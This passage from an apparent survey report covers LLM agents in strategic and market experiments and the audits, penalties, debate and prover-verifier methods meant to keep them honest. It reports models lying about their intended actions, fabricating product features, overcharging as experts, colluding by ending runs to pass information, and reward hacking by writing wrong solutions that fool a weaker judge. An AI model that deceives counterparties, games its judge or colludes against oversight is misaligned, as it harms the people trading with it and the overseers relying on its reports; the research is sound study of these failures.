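In the restaurant game, each agent earns 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. The expensive dish is always better for the agent that orders it, because the others pay most of the extra cost. GPT-5.2 agents usually announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned 2. Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99. Both models' announcements were nearly always false, though Llama's did no harm. Anyone who had watched a few rounds could have predicted the orders.

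Agents could also become more honest without becoming more cooperative. In the shared-pool game, GPT-5.2 broke 97 percent of its announcements in the first round and 5 percent in the last. By then it earned 5.03 a round, barely more than the 5 it would earn if nobody contributed. Claude's broken announcements fell from 100 to 8 percent, and its payoff rose from 5 to 6.07. In the volunteering game, however, GPT-5.2's rate of broken announcements rose from 10 to 33 percent.

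#### Groups that mix models

Shi and colleagues also placed one or two agents of one model among agents of another. In the restaurant game, a single Llama agent that announced first earned 0.82 a round among four GPT-5.2 agents, which earned 2.37 each. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. The Llama agent did worse when it announced last, after seeing everyone else's announcement. When a Claude agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents, all five earned 2 a round.

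Shi and colleagues attribute the result to Llama treating announcements as binding while the other two models treat them as cheap talk. When the others announce that they will order the cheap dish, Llama orders it, and the others then order the expensive one.

Other results in the study cast doubt on this explanation. When Llama was alone among Claude agents and announced first, only 14 percent of the Claude agents' announcements were deceptive, yet Llama lost more in this setting. Its payoff there implies that it ordered the cheap dish about half the time, although the Claude agents mostly announced, truthfully, that they would not. Llama's own announcements were deceptive 55 percent of the time. Llama may tend to cooperate in this game whatever the others announce. The study did not include a version without announcements, which could have settled the question.

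The losses also depend on the group and the game. Two Llama agents among three GPT-5.2 agents earned more than the GPT-5.2 agents did. In the bar game, a lone Claude agent among four Llama agents earned 7.4 or more, while the Llama agents earned almost nothing. But its presence did not lower their earnings, because all-Llama groups nearly always stayed home and earned nothing either.

### Messages that steady an agent's choices

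Messages can affect behavior even when their content hardly matters. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small open-weight models (7 to 9 billion parameters) play four two-player games for ten rounds. The games ranged from the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by not cooperating, to one where cooperating is always best. In half the trials, each agent sent one sentence before choosing.

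Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8 percent of the time without messages and 18.9 percent of the time with them. Of 96 combinations of model, game and setting, 71 became significantly steadier with messages and five became less steady. Agents also cooperated more and earned more.

Qwen and Granite account for most of the average reduction in switching. Without messages, both switched in more than 90 percent of rounds, far more often than random choice would produce. Messages cut their switching rates by 83 and 74 percentage points respectively, compared with 15 points for Gemma and 8 for Falcon. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lorè and Heydari, 2026), an earlier study of the prisoner's dilemma alone, also found that the most erratic models gained the most.

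Lorè and colleagues then replayed past decisions and changed only the latest message. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered expected switching by 12.9 points compared with no message. Irrelevant text lowered it by 7.4 points, but the same text raised it by 8.2 points when labeled as the partner's message. Qwen's own message, relabeled as the partner's, lowered switching as much as the real one. For Falcon, irrelevant text had about the same effect as a real message. So an agent that switches less after a message has not necessarily learned anything from its partner, and the researchers did not measure whether the messages were true.

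Messages can greatly increase cooperation when agents mainly need to coordinate. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) studies a game in which four agents each choose to hunt stag or hare. Hunting stag earns an agent 10 if all four do it and nothing otherwise, while hunting hare always earns 3. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which a one-word message raised cooperation from 0 to 96.7 percent. Truthful messages are easy to sustain because an agent that hunts hare gains nothing by misleading the others.

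El Mir and colleagues replaced one of the four agents with a program that always announced "stag" and hunted hare, which made full cooperation impossible. The other three agents chose stag 98 percent of the time in the first round, 43 percent in the second and still 38 percent in the fifth, after four false announcements. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually stopped choosing stag permanently after the first false announcement and earned an average of 2.42 a round, while Qwen and Llama usually kept choosing it and earned 0.45. A receiver may therefore keep acting on messages from an agent that it has seen lie, whereas the theory of repeated games assumes that it stops.

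Small changes to the prompt also affected cooperation. When agents could see only their two neighbors' messages and the prompt stated this, all four cooperated in 5 percent of rounds. When the prompt did not mention this restriction or the number of players, all four cooperated in every round.

### What a payoff in a prompt can show

Economists pay human subjects according to the outcome, so the payoffs in the instructions are real. A prompted model receives nothing, so its stated payoff is one more instruction, which it may follow, ignore or weigh against what it learned in training. When a model tells the truth against its stated interest, it may value honesty, it may not have worked out how to gain by lying, or it may not treat the payoff as its own.

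A few clear cases in a prompting experiment are enough to show that a model can do something. Gemini 3.5 Flash can find a partition equilibrium, and all three of Shi and colleagues' models can write a plan to announce one thing and do another without any training for the task. It is much harder to infer how often a model will do this elsewhere, since the rate for a single model varied by at least 60 percentage points between games. Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates for deployed systems.

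Real stakes could make agents more or less honest than they were in these experiments. A company whose agent loses money by being too open may rewrite the prompt or retrain the model, and in the bargaining study, training on profit made agents less honest. A company that depends on repeat customers may instead make its agent more open. In all the experiments in this section, the models' weights stayed fixed and nobody revised their instructions in response to the results.

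The experiments would be more informative about a particular deployment if they used its incentives. A marketplace could test whether a supplier's agent will misreport stock by running it with its actual instructions against buyers that respond as real ones do, including some that sometimes believe a false figure. The test should also include cases where a vague answer yields a higher payoff than an exact one, which the Crawford–Sobel benchmark left out.

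## What audits, penalties and reputation systems cost

A marketplace that expects its suppliers' agents to misreport can check some of their reports and punish the false ones. This can make honest reporting more profitable than misreporting even when the reports include no proof, but somebody has to pay for the checks and for any errors in them.

### How often to check

Suppose a lie gains the supplier V if nobody catches it. If the marketplace catches it, the supplier forfeits V and also loses L, for instance through a fine or a deposit. With a detection probability of p, the lie brings (1 − p)V − pL on average, compared with 0 for the truth. The supplier has no reason to lie if

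p ≥ V/(V + L).

If V is 10, the marketplace must catch at least 20 percent of lies when L is 40, and at least 50 percent when L is 10. If it can take back only the gain from a liar, it must catch every lie. This is nearly the case for an agent that has posted no deposit and whose operator can give it a new name.

The condition applies to the probability that a lie is detected, so checks that miss some lies have to be more frequent. If a check exposes only 80 percent of lies, the marketplace must check 25 percent of reports when L is 40 and 62.5 percent when L is 10. When L is 0, even checking every report is not enough.

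### Pricing the checks

In the example where the warehouse is full half the time, multiplying the earlier payoffs by ten means that a short supplier gains 10 by claiming to be full. Truthful reports are then worth a combined 15 per deal to the two sides. The marketplace needs to check only claims of a full warehouse, because no supplier gains by falsely claiming to be short.

Suppose each check costs 3, always catches a lie, and wrongly flags an honest supplier 5 percent of the time. A false alarm shrinks an order that should have been large, which costs the supplier 20 and the buyer 10. The table shows average costs per deal. It leaves out the fine that the supplier also pays, because the marketplace receives that money.

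| Penalty L | "Full" claims checked | Cost of checking | Cost of false alarms | Highest price per check at which truth is worth having |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20% | 0.30 | 0.15 | 148.5 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.38 | 58.5 |
| 0 | 100% | 1.50 | 0.75 | 28.5 |

In this example, checking is worth more than it costs, whatever the size of the penalty. The fee on large orders described earlier would cost even less, but it works only where honest suppliers gain more from a large order than liars do.

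The table also makes heavy penalties look better than they may be. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) studies a firm that can choose both the detection rate and the penalty. Deterrence depends only on the probability of detection multiplied by what a caught liar loses in total, so the firm can double the loss and halve the checks. A firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more checks. If the harm to an honest supplier were proportional to the penalty, having fewer false accusations would exactly offset the greater harm from each. The case for mild penalties is strongest when the harm grows faster than the penalty, for instance when a large fine puts an honest supplier out of business.

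Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also find that welfare is highest at the lowest audit rate that deters lying. Beyond that rate, extra checks find no additional liars but still produce false alarms.

Honest suppliers may also have to spend money supporting their claims. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) considers people with claims on an estate that is too small to pay them all. Claimants pay to support their claims, and a false dollar costs at least as much to support as a true one. They claim truthfully only if supporting a true dollar never costs more than it brings in and supporting a false dollar never costs less. With two claimants, the most forgiving division rule keeps claims truthful as long as a true dollar costs at most 50 cents to support and a false one at least 50 cents. Under proportional division, the most widely used rule, any positive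 cost of supporting true claims can stop people from claiming truthfully. A marketplace that demands more paperwork to stop exaggeration may therefore lead honest suppliers to claim too little.

### Checking only the suspicious reports

In *Optimal contracts and competitive markets with costly state verification* (1979), Robert Townsend studied a lender who can learn a borrower's return only by paying to check it. Economists call this kind of problem *costly state verification*, after the paper.

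Suppose the return is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a check costs 0.1, and the lender needs to receive 0.3 on average after paying for checks. Without checks, the borrower would always report a return of 0. With a check every time, the lender would spend 0.1 on each loan. Townsend's answer is an ordinary debt contract. The borrower owes a fixed amount, and the lender checks only if the borrower reports that it can't pay, then takes whatever there is. The fixed payment here is 0.442, so the lender checks 44 percent of the time and spends an average of 0.044 per loan.

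The payment has to be the same for every report that the lender doesn't check, because otherwise the borrower would choose the report with the lowest payment. A borrower that can pay gains nothing by claiming it can't, since that claim triggers a check. The lender can therefore focus its checks on reports that would lower the payment.

In Townsend's model, the lender always checks a bad report. Later work combined payments with random audits, and Zumer and colleagues cite Border and Sobel (1987) as an example.

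### An auditor with nothing to find

Universal honesty is not an equilibrium when the buyer pays for its own audits, unless it can commit to an audit rate. If every supplier reported honestly, the audits would never find a lie, and the buyer would save money by stopping them. Suppliers that expected this would start lying again.

If the buyer can't commit to a checking rate in advance, the buyer checks at random and short suppliers lie at random. In the warehouse example, a false claim of a full warehouse costs the buyer 30 and a check costs 3. Ignoring false alarms, the buyer is indifferent about checking when 10 percent of "full" claims are false, which happens when short suppliers lie one time in nine. Short suppliers are indifferent about lying when the buyer checks at the rate V/(V + L).

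A higher fine doesn't reduce lying here. Raising it from 10 to 40 lets the buyer check 20 percent of claims instead of 50, but 10 percent of claims are still false, because that share depends only on what the buyer pays for a check and gains from catching a lie. If the buyer keeps the fine of 40, catching a lie is worth 70 to it, and the share of false claims falls to about 4 percent.

An auditor can realistically commit to checking reports where it publishes its rules or the law requires the checks. A marketplace could also assign the auditing to a program that has its own budget and selects reports at random.

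### Choosing audit rates in advance

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) works out the best audit rates for an auditor that can commit to them. It assumes that if several equilibria exist, the agents play the one that is worst for the auditor.

In their example, half of the agents deserve a payment of 1 and half deserve 2. An agent that falsely claims the higher payment gains 1 if it is not caught, but a caught liar ends up 3 worse off than if it had been honest. The deterrence condition therefore puts the threshold audit rate at 1/4. Just below that rate, all agents claim the higher payment and the auditor's payoff is about 0.25, while just above it all are honest and the payoff is about 1.88. Auditing every high claim still gives 1.5, so an auditor that is unsure of the threshold should audit more rather than less.

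If the budget lets the auditor check no more than a quarter of the agents in this example, universal lying is an equilibrium, because the checks are spread over everyone's claims. When there are many possible claims, agents with enough to gain from honesty tell the truth, and the rest make the false claim with the highest expected payoff, given the audit rates. Das and colleagues give a fast algorithm for finding nearly optimal audit rates. They also prove that heavier penalties never make the outcome worse, but in their model the auditor never finds an honest agent guilty.

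Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that when agents differ in what they lose if caught lying, the best uniform audit rate deters only some of them, so continued lying does not prove that the rate is too low.

*An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards* (Ertemel, 2026) shows that an operator can also reduce V by changing the payoff from a given report. Suppose two suppliers share a budget of 3. Each has a documented claim of 1, which may really be 3. If only one claims 3, proportional division gives it 2.25, while a rule that pays the smaller claim in full gives it 2. With a fine of 1, deterring a false claim against an honest rival who claims 1 requires an audit rate of 56 percent under proportional division and 50 percent under the other rule.

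The incentive to lie also depends on whether the operator checks suppliers together or separately. In Ertemel's numerical example, the budget is 4, the fine is 1, and both suppliers are owed 1 but claim 3. If the operator flips a separate coin for each supplier, it sometimes catches only one, and the other then gets 3 instead of the 2 it would get if neither were caught. Lying pays 1.25 on average, compared with 1 for the truth. If a single coin decides whether to check both or neither, the expected number of checks is the same, but lying pays only 1 on average, the same as the truth.

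### A trader and a risk manager

All these results assume agents that weigh a gain against a risk. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) tested audits on language models, using GPT-4.1 as both the trader that proposes deals and the risk manager that approves or rejects them. In about half of the episodes, the proposal was barely within the firm's risk limits.

The trader could attach *typed claims*, which are fixed fields that a program can check. The claims covered the trader's intent (hedging or speculating), whether the risk was within the limit, whether the exposure to price changes was bounded, and the trader's confidence. The risk manager audited these claims at random.

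With typed claims, the risk manager approved more than 96 percent of the borderline proposals at every audit rate. Without them, it approved about 9 percent with no audits and none when it audited every proposal. At an audit rate of 30 percent, the two agents' combined payoff averaged 1.61 with typed claims and 0.13 without them. Fewer than 1 percent of approved proposals broke the limits in this comparison.

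The borderline proposals all complied with the limits, so every rejection meant losing a worthwhile deal. But most of these losses resulted from the experiment's design, in which the risk manager was instructed to reject borderline proposals that lacked typed claims. The experiment shows how such caution loses worthwhile deals and how checkable claims can prevent those losses.

Bańka and Chudziak's results are weaker evidence that audits deter lies. Approval was worth 1 to the trader and the penalty was 2, so the simple condition requires a detection rate of at least 33 percent. In a version with more temptation, the values were 2 and 1, which raises the minimum to 67 percent. The audit rate was 30 percent in both versions, below both thresholds, yet only 0.2 and 0.4 percent of approvals were bad. Bad approvals were also rare in the main comparison when there were no audits. Bańka and Chudziak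 attribute the low rates to deterrence, but GPT-4.1 may have tended not to lie even without audits, or the approval rule may have screened out most bad proposals. The same doubt applies to their finding that checking one claim per audit was about as safe as checking all four.

### Merchants that invent product features

Language models lied far more in a study of online listings. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had four models write listings for real products while seeing only some of each product's attributes. Under competitive pressure, models instructed to be honest still had fabrication rates of 63 to 80 percent. Yang and colleagues describe this as a share of listings, though their formal measure is the share of added attributes that the product's record doesn't support.

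Rewording the instruction didn't reliably reduce fabrication. The most effective version warned of a reputation penalty, but when the models were also told to win at all costs, fabrication rates were still 43 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 48 percent for GPT-4.1-mini, 72 percent for Llama and 81 percent for Gemma.

#### A penalty based on complaints

The platform in this study never learns whether a listing is true. It sees only complaints, which some misled buyers never make and some satisfied buyers make by mistake. Each seller has a reputation r between 0 and 1, which recovers slowly and falls each round by

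c(1 + λr) · max(0, D − τ).

Here D is the seller's complaint rate, c sets the overall severity, and τ is an allowance for false complaints. About 5 percent of satisfied buyers complained by mistake, and τ was 0.075. A seller with complaints from 5 percent of buyers therefore lost nothing, while one with 17.5 percent was penalized for the 10 percentage points above the allowance.

The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty harsher for sellers with better reputations. Yang and colleagues assume buyers scrutinize trusted sellers less, so each complaint about a trusted seller reflects more deception. With λ at about 3.6, the penalty for the same excess is 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with a reputation of 0.

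Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule. They lost 11 percent without the allowance and 9 percent under a flat penalty on all complaints. A liar could exploit the allowance by keeping its complaints just below 7.5 percent, but the researchers calculate that it would then mislead only about 2 percent of buyers. That share rises to 12.5 percent if a fifth of satisfied buyers complain by mistake. Models instructed to try this strategy fabricated too much and lost their reputations.

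#### Why the penalty was not enough

The penalty alone hardly changed what the merchants wrote. When Yang and colleagues gave a neutral note at the same moments to merchants that lost reputation for lying and to merchants that didn't, both groups fabricated about equally often.

Fabrication fell only when merchants received a different note after their score dropped. The note told them to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider anything that might have hurt them, without mentioning honesty or fabrication. When the lesson stayed in the merchants' memory, fabrication rates fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. Without that memory, merchants started fabricating again once their reputations recovered. When every prompt explained the penalty, the models wrote about correcting themselves but still fabricated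 about half of what they added.

The models apparently didn't connect their lost sales with their own claims. The deterrence formula assumes that they do. A platform may be unable to put such a note into a merchant's instructions, although a merchant that is losing sales has a reason to add one. Even without the note, the penalty protects buyers somewhat, because sellers with low reputations sell less. The comparison between penalty rules doesn't show how much, because all the merchants in it received the note.

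### Expert services

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated markets like those for car repair or medical care, in which only the expert knows what the consumer needs. Four GPT-5.1 experts competed for four GPT-5.1 consumers. Half the problems were small and cost 2 to fix, and the rest were big and cost 6. A consumer gained 10 if the treatment worked.

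Erlei and Meub varied three rules. Under liability, experts had to fix the consumer's problem. Under verifiability, they could charge only for the treatment they gave. Under reputation, consumers could recognize the experts they had dealt with before.

Liability worked best in one-round markets. All consumers took part and, by design, every problem was fixed, though experts not instructed to care about others still overcharged. Without any rule, consumers dealt only with experts instructed to maximize both sides' total payoff.

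Over 16 rounds, most consumers took part even without liability. The table shows how often experts left a big problem unfixed by choosing the cheap treatment. The figures for people come from an earlier laboratory experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter.

| Rule | People | GPT-5.1, no stated goal | GPT-5.1, own payoff only | GPT-5.1, fairness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% | 100% | 2% |
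| Reputation | 64% | 87% | 100% | 5% |
| Verifiability | 53% | 100% | 97% | 0% |
| Both | 36% | 99% | 100% | 2% |

The rules made people more honest but had little effect on the models. The goal in the expert's prompt, which a consumer can't see, mattered much more.

Verifiability did not work as theory predicts. The GPT-5.1 consumers looked mainly at how low the prices were, when they should have looked for equal profit margins. An expert that charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one earns a profit of 1 either way, so it has no reason to cheat. The consumers also kept going to experts that had cheated them, so experts with a bad reputation lost little business.

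The study's income figures are harder to interpret. If experts leave every big problem unfixed and half of all problems are big, total income can't average more than 12 a round. Yet it averaged about 15 in the market with self-interested experts and no rules. Some income differences between conditions may therefore reflect which problems came up.

### Deposits in online retail

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings alone with ratings plus a *warrant*, a deposit that a seller may stake on a claim, in a simulated market of ten GPT-4o sellers and ten GPT-4o buyers. A good product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, while a poor one cost $2, so selling a poor product as good earned $6 instead of $4. A buyer could challenge a warranted claim for $1. If the claim was false, the seller lost an $8 deposit, which turned the $6 profit into a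 $2 loss.

A lie thus gains the seller $2 if the buyer doesn't challenge it, and leaves the seller $6 worse off than honesty if the buyer does. The condition gives a threshold challenge probability of 2/(2 + 6), or 1/4, and Lei and colleagues derive the same figure. Buyers have a reason to challenge whenever they think the chance of a lie is above 1/8, so their threat to challenge is credible without an auditor that commits in advance.

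In five runs of ten rounds each, sellers misrepresented about 13 percent of sales with ratings alone and 3 percent with warrants available. Sellers' total profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625 with warrants, and buyers' total gain rose from $776 to $1,485.

This was not a fair test of ratings, because buyers could afford everything on offer and every product sold, so a bad rating never lost a seller a sale. Sellers that cared only about profit would have lied every time, with or without warrants, since they could leave false claims unwarranted. The agents were much more honest than that, and payoffs alone don't explain why warrants helped.

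Lei and colleagues also sent sellers messages about financial pressure. When the messages were about platform fees and debt, sellers made 0 and 1 misrepresented sales per run with warrants, compared with 7 to 10 with ratings alone. When the messages were about a price war, they made 8 with warrants and 10 without. Lei and colleagues suggest that a price war makes honesty less profitable, but the platform fixed all prices, so no price war actually took place.

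### Agents that ignore sanctions and hosts that cheat

Punishment also failed to change behavior in a simulated town. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, let Grok agents report thefts, assaults and other crimes. A signed record of every action proved 92 percent of reports, compared with 42 percent for other agents' testimony alone. But the typical sanctioned agent committed its next crime within about one hour of game time. One agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions, so this result mostly reflects a single offender, whose prompt encouraged crime.

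In another of the team's experiments, three organizations ran the agents, and one of them also hosted the town's records. When the host cheated, it upheld none of 42 complaints against its own agents and all 55 of its false reports against innocent ones. When every organization checked a shared record for itself, the same cheating led to no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs. Hyland-Wood and colleagues designed the record system they were testing, and the agents had no way to attack it. Still, the result identifies keeping the auditor honest as a cost that the deterrence formula omits.

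### The bill, including delay

The market studies measured several costs.

| Cost | What the study found |
|---|---|
| Checking | Auditing every proposal instead of none lowered the combined payoff from 1.64 to 1.54 (Bańka and Chudziak) |
| False penalties | Honest sellers lost 4 percent of their sales under three standard reputation formulas (Yang and colleagues) |
| Deals refused | Most consumers stayed out of one-round markets that had no rules (Erlei and Meub) |
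| Money tied up | Backing a claim of good quality took a deposit equal to the product's full price (Lei and colleagues) |

None of them accounts for the loss caused by delay. Checking before the deal holds up the order, but checking afterward deters lying less. Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025) point out in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* that an early check lets the planner withhold the resource from a liar, whereas a liar caught by a late check has already benefited.

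If a caught liar keeps the gain V and loses only the penalty L, the probability of detection must be at least V/L to deter lying. With a V of 10 and an L of 40, this raises the requirement from 20 percent, when a caught liar also forfeits V, to 25 percent. If the penalty arrives five rounds later and the agent discounts each round by a factor of 0.9, the requirement is 42 percent. With an L of 10, an immediate penalty deters lying only if the marketplace catches every lie, and a penalty five rounds later never deters it.

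When agents interact repeatedly, a few late audits can be enough to deter lying. Dai and colleagues study a planner that repeatedly gives a resource to one of several agents, can't fine them, and can audit only the winner, after the fact. Their scheme uses later rounds to punish lies. The total welfare loss stays bounded however many rounds there are, and the number of audits grows at most with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the bound on audits only doubles between a thousand rounds and a million. That bound also grows with the cube of the number of agents, and the scheme needs the same agents to stay throughout.

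## When verification or interpretability must replace incentives

A marketplace can make honesty an agent's best choice only if lying risks something the agent cares about. Sometimes no reward or penalty can create that risk. The receiver then has to check the claim, or someone has to examine the internals of the agent that made it.

### Where rewards and penalties run out

A large conflict of interest is hardest to overcome in a single encounter. Suppose a supplier's agent takes payment up front from a buyer it will never deal with again, and the supplier will have closed down before the delivery is due. The supplier has no future trade to lose and cannot be fined.

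Other lies are never detected. An agent may claim to have deleted a customer's records but keep a copy that nobody ever finds. The detection rate needed to deter a lie, V/(V + L), is above zero for any finite penalty, so no such penalty can deter a lie that is never detected.

A penalty can also be too small to deter lying. If an agent posts a $100 deposit, gains $1,000 from a lie and moves the money out of the marketplace's reach, it ends up $900 ahead even if the marketplace always catches the lie and keeps the deposit.

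Peer scoring can fail through collusion because it relies on each inspector wanting to break a deal to approve every shipment, and AI agents may not want to. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) cites reports on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others.

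If the agent's aims are unknown, a reward can increase misreporting. For example, a fee that cancels an upward bias of 0.12 would lead a supplier that wants orders 0.12 too low to understate its stock by 0.24 instead of 0.12.

Some agents don't respond to incentives. In the study of online listings, merchants that lost reputation for lying kept fabricating about as often as those that hadn't.

### Checking the claim itself

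A receiver that can check a claim doesn't need to know what the sender wants, because it can ignore anything the sender fails to establish. Mathematical proofs are the clearest case. Duclaux and colleagues formalized their theorems in 159,000 lines of Lean, and language models wrote most of the code. Readers don't have to trust the models, because Lean has a small core program that checks every step. But they still need to trust that program and a library of logic, and to confirm that ten basic definitions mean what they should.

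A supplier's agent could prove that a delivery schedule meets every deadline, given the stock and the travel times. But most claims in ordinary language have no such proof.

#### Debate

When an argument is too long for the receiver to check, a second agent can look for the errors. In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems defend opposite answers before a weaker judge, whose verdict determines their rewards. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The agent defending the change traces the function and cites a library's documentation, and the critic replies that the production system runs a different version of that library. The judge then has to check only the version, without understanding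 the rest of the code.

The original theorem shows that such a judge can settle problems far beyond its own computing power, assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, add that debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful.

In the *obfuscated arguments* problem, a dishonest debater exploits both sides' limited computing power by breaking an easy question into many subclaims so difficult that neither side can find the false one. The honest debater knows there is an error somewhere but loses because it can't point to it.

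Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules of debate to handle arguments containing an error that neither side can locate. One agent, the prover, splits its argument into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If the argument contains a hidden error, the estimator can assign low probabilities, and the prover can't reliably show that any of them is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover with comparable computing effort.

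The protocol puts honest provers at a disadvantage when their arguments are sensitive to small changes in probability. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 independent steps all being right. If each step has a 99.9 percent chance of being right, the conclusion has a 90 percent chance, but at 99 percent per step it drops to 37 percent. The protocol rejects arguments this sensitive even when they are correct, so an honest prover is sure to win only if it can find a more stable argument.

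#### Checking a single agent

Chen, Kalai and Xi remove the second debater. Suppose an agent claims that most of 10,000 product reviews are favorable, but only a person can classify a review reliably. Suppose too that changing up to 5 percent of the classifications would not change the right answer. A false answer then requires more than 500 false classifications. If the agent commits to its full list of classifications in advance, a person who checks 60 of them at random has a 95 percent chance of finding a false one. The same 60 checks would be enough for a million reviews.

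This works only for answers that a few errors can't change. If the question were whether the number of favorable reviews is even, one wrong classification would reverse the answer, and the person would have to check every review. An earlier impossibility result shows that no efficient method covers every such case.

The agent must also be unable to adapt its list to the questions. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, ensure this by saving a snapshot of the agent, asking one question, restoring the snapshot and asking the next, so that no answer can depend on the other questions. In their experiment, the verifier made about 76 checks on computations of up to 67 million judgments by an image classifier. Checking was faster than redoing the computation only above about seven million judgments. The method requires control of the machine that runs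 the agent, which a marketplace might have but a buyer usually doesn't. It fails if the agent can keep notes outside the snapshot.

#### What tests of debate have found

The theorems assume a judge that decides small questions correctly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people and language models chose between two statements about unfamiliar technologies before and after a debate. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, still not far above guessing. Hearing a single expert argue for one answer did not help them.

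The results for AI judges, which matter more when the receiver is an AI agent, were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though the drop could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly improve the group's accuracy.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation. They tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming problems and logic puzzles, and a critic helped in three. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to treat its objections as testimony instead of checking them. Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers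 7 to 10 percentage points less often. A single critique worked about as well as a full exchange. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a marketplace could run the same test on its own judge and critic.

Debate can also shape what a model learns. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using the votes of a weaker judge model as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned the share of the votes that the solver lost. The two rewards always add to 1, so the solver and critic, unlike the two shipment inspectors, can't both gain by colluding.

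With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. But the critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for useful objections.

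#### Prover-verifier games

A model can also learn to write answers that a weaker model can check. In a *prover-verifier game*, a verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. One prover earns rewards for convincing the verifier with correct solutions, and a second, "sneaky" prover earns them for convincing it with incorrect solutions. Ideally, the verifier accepts every correct solution from the first prover, and no incorrect solution can fool it.

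Training a model to give checkable answers may make it less accurate. In a 2024 experiment by Kirchner and others, a model trained to be both correct and checkable solved 60 percent of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 80 percent for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid this loss by training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in a checkable form. Their solver was right 57.0 percent of the time, and 56.9 percent of the rewritten solutions were correct. A single model trained to do both tasks was right 22.3 percent of the time.

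Kim and Lee prove that the equilibria of their game are exactly the ideal results, in which the rewritten solutions keep the solver's answers. The proof assumes that the provers find their best replies to the verifier. In practice, the verifier's training includes only the false solutions that the sneaky model finds, so it may still accept others. The training also uses problems with known answers. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check, although *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that Kirchner and others found that their method made solutions easier to check for raters with little time.

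### Reading the other agent's program

If only the supplier can read the warehouse meter, the buyer can't learn how much stock there is through debate or a prover-verifier game. But the buyer may be able to check the program that turns the reading into a message. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced *program equilibrium* in 2004 for games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code before acting.

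The supplier that wants a large order even when it is short can submit a program that copies the meter reading into the message. The buyer can submit one that follows the message if the supplier's code exactly matches this copying program, and orders small otherwise. As before, the supplier earns 1.5 on average from truthful messages and 0.5 from ignored ones, while the buyer gets the most it can. Neither gains by switching programs, even in a single encounter, so truthful messaging is an equilibrium.

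DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid the need for an exact match by having programs simulate each other. Other work uses proofs instead. In Duclaux and colleagues' version, two programs each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other gets −1. A program called DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a length limit, that the other program will cooperate with it.

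Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the limit on proof length is large enough, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. If a short enough proof existed, DupocBot would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true. So the proof exists, and both copies cooperate. No program can exploit DupocBot, because it never cooperates without a valid proof that the other program will cooperate.

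#### When the code is only partly visible

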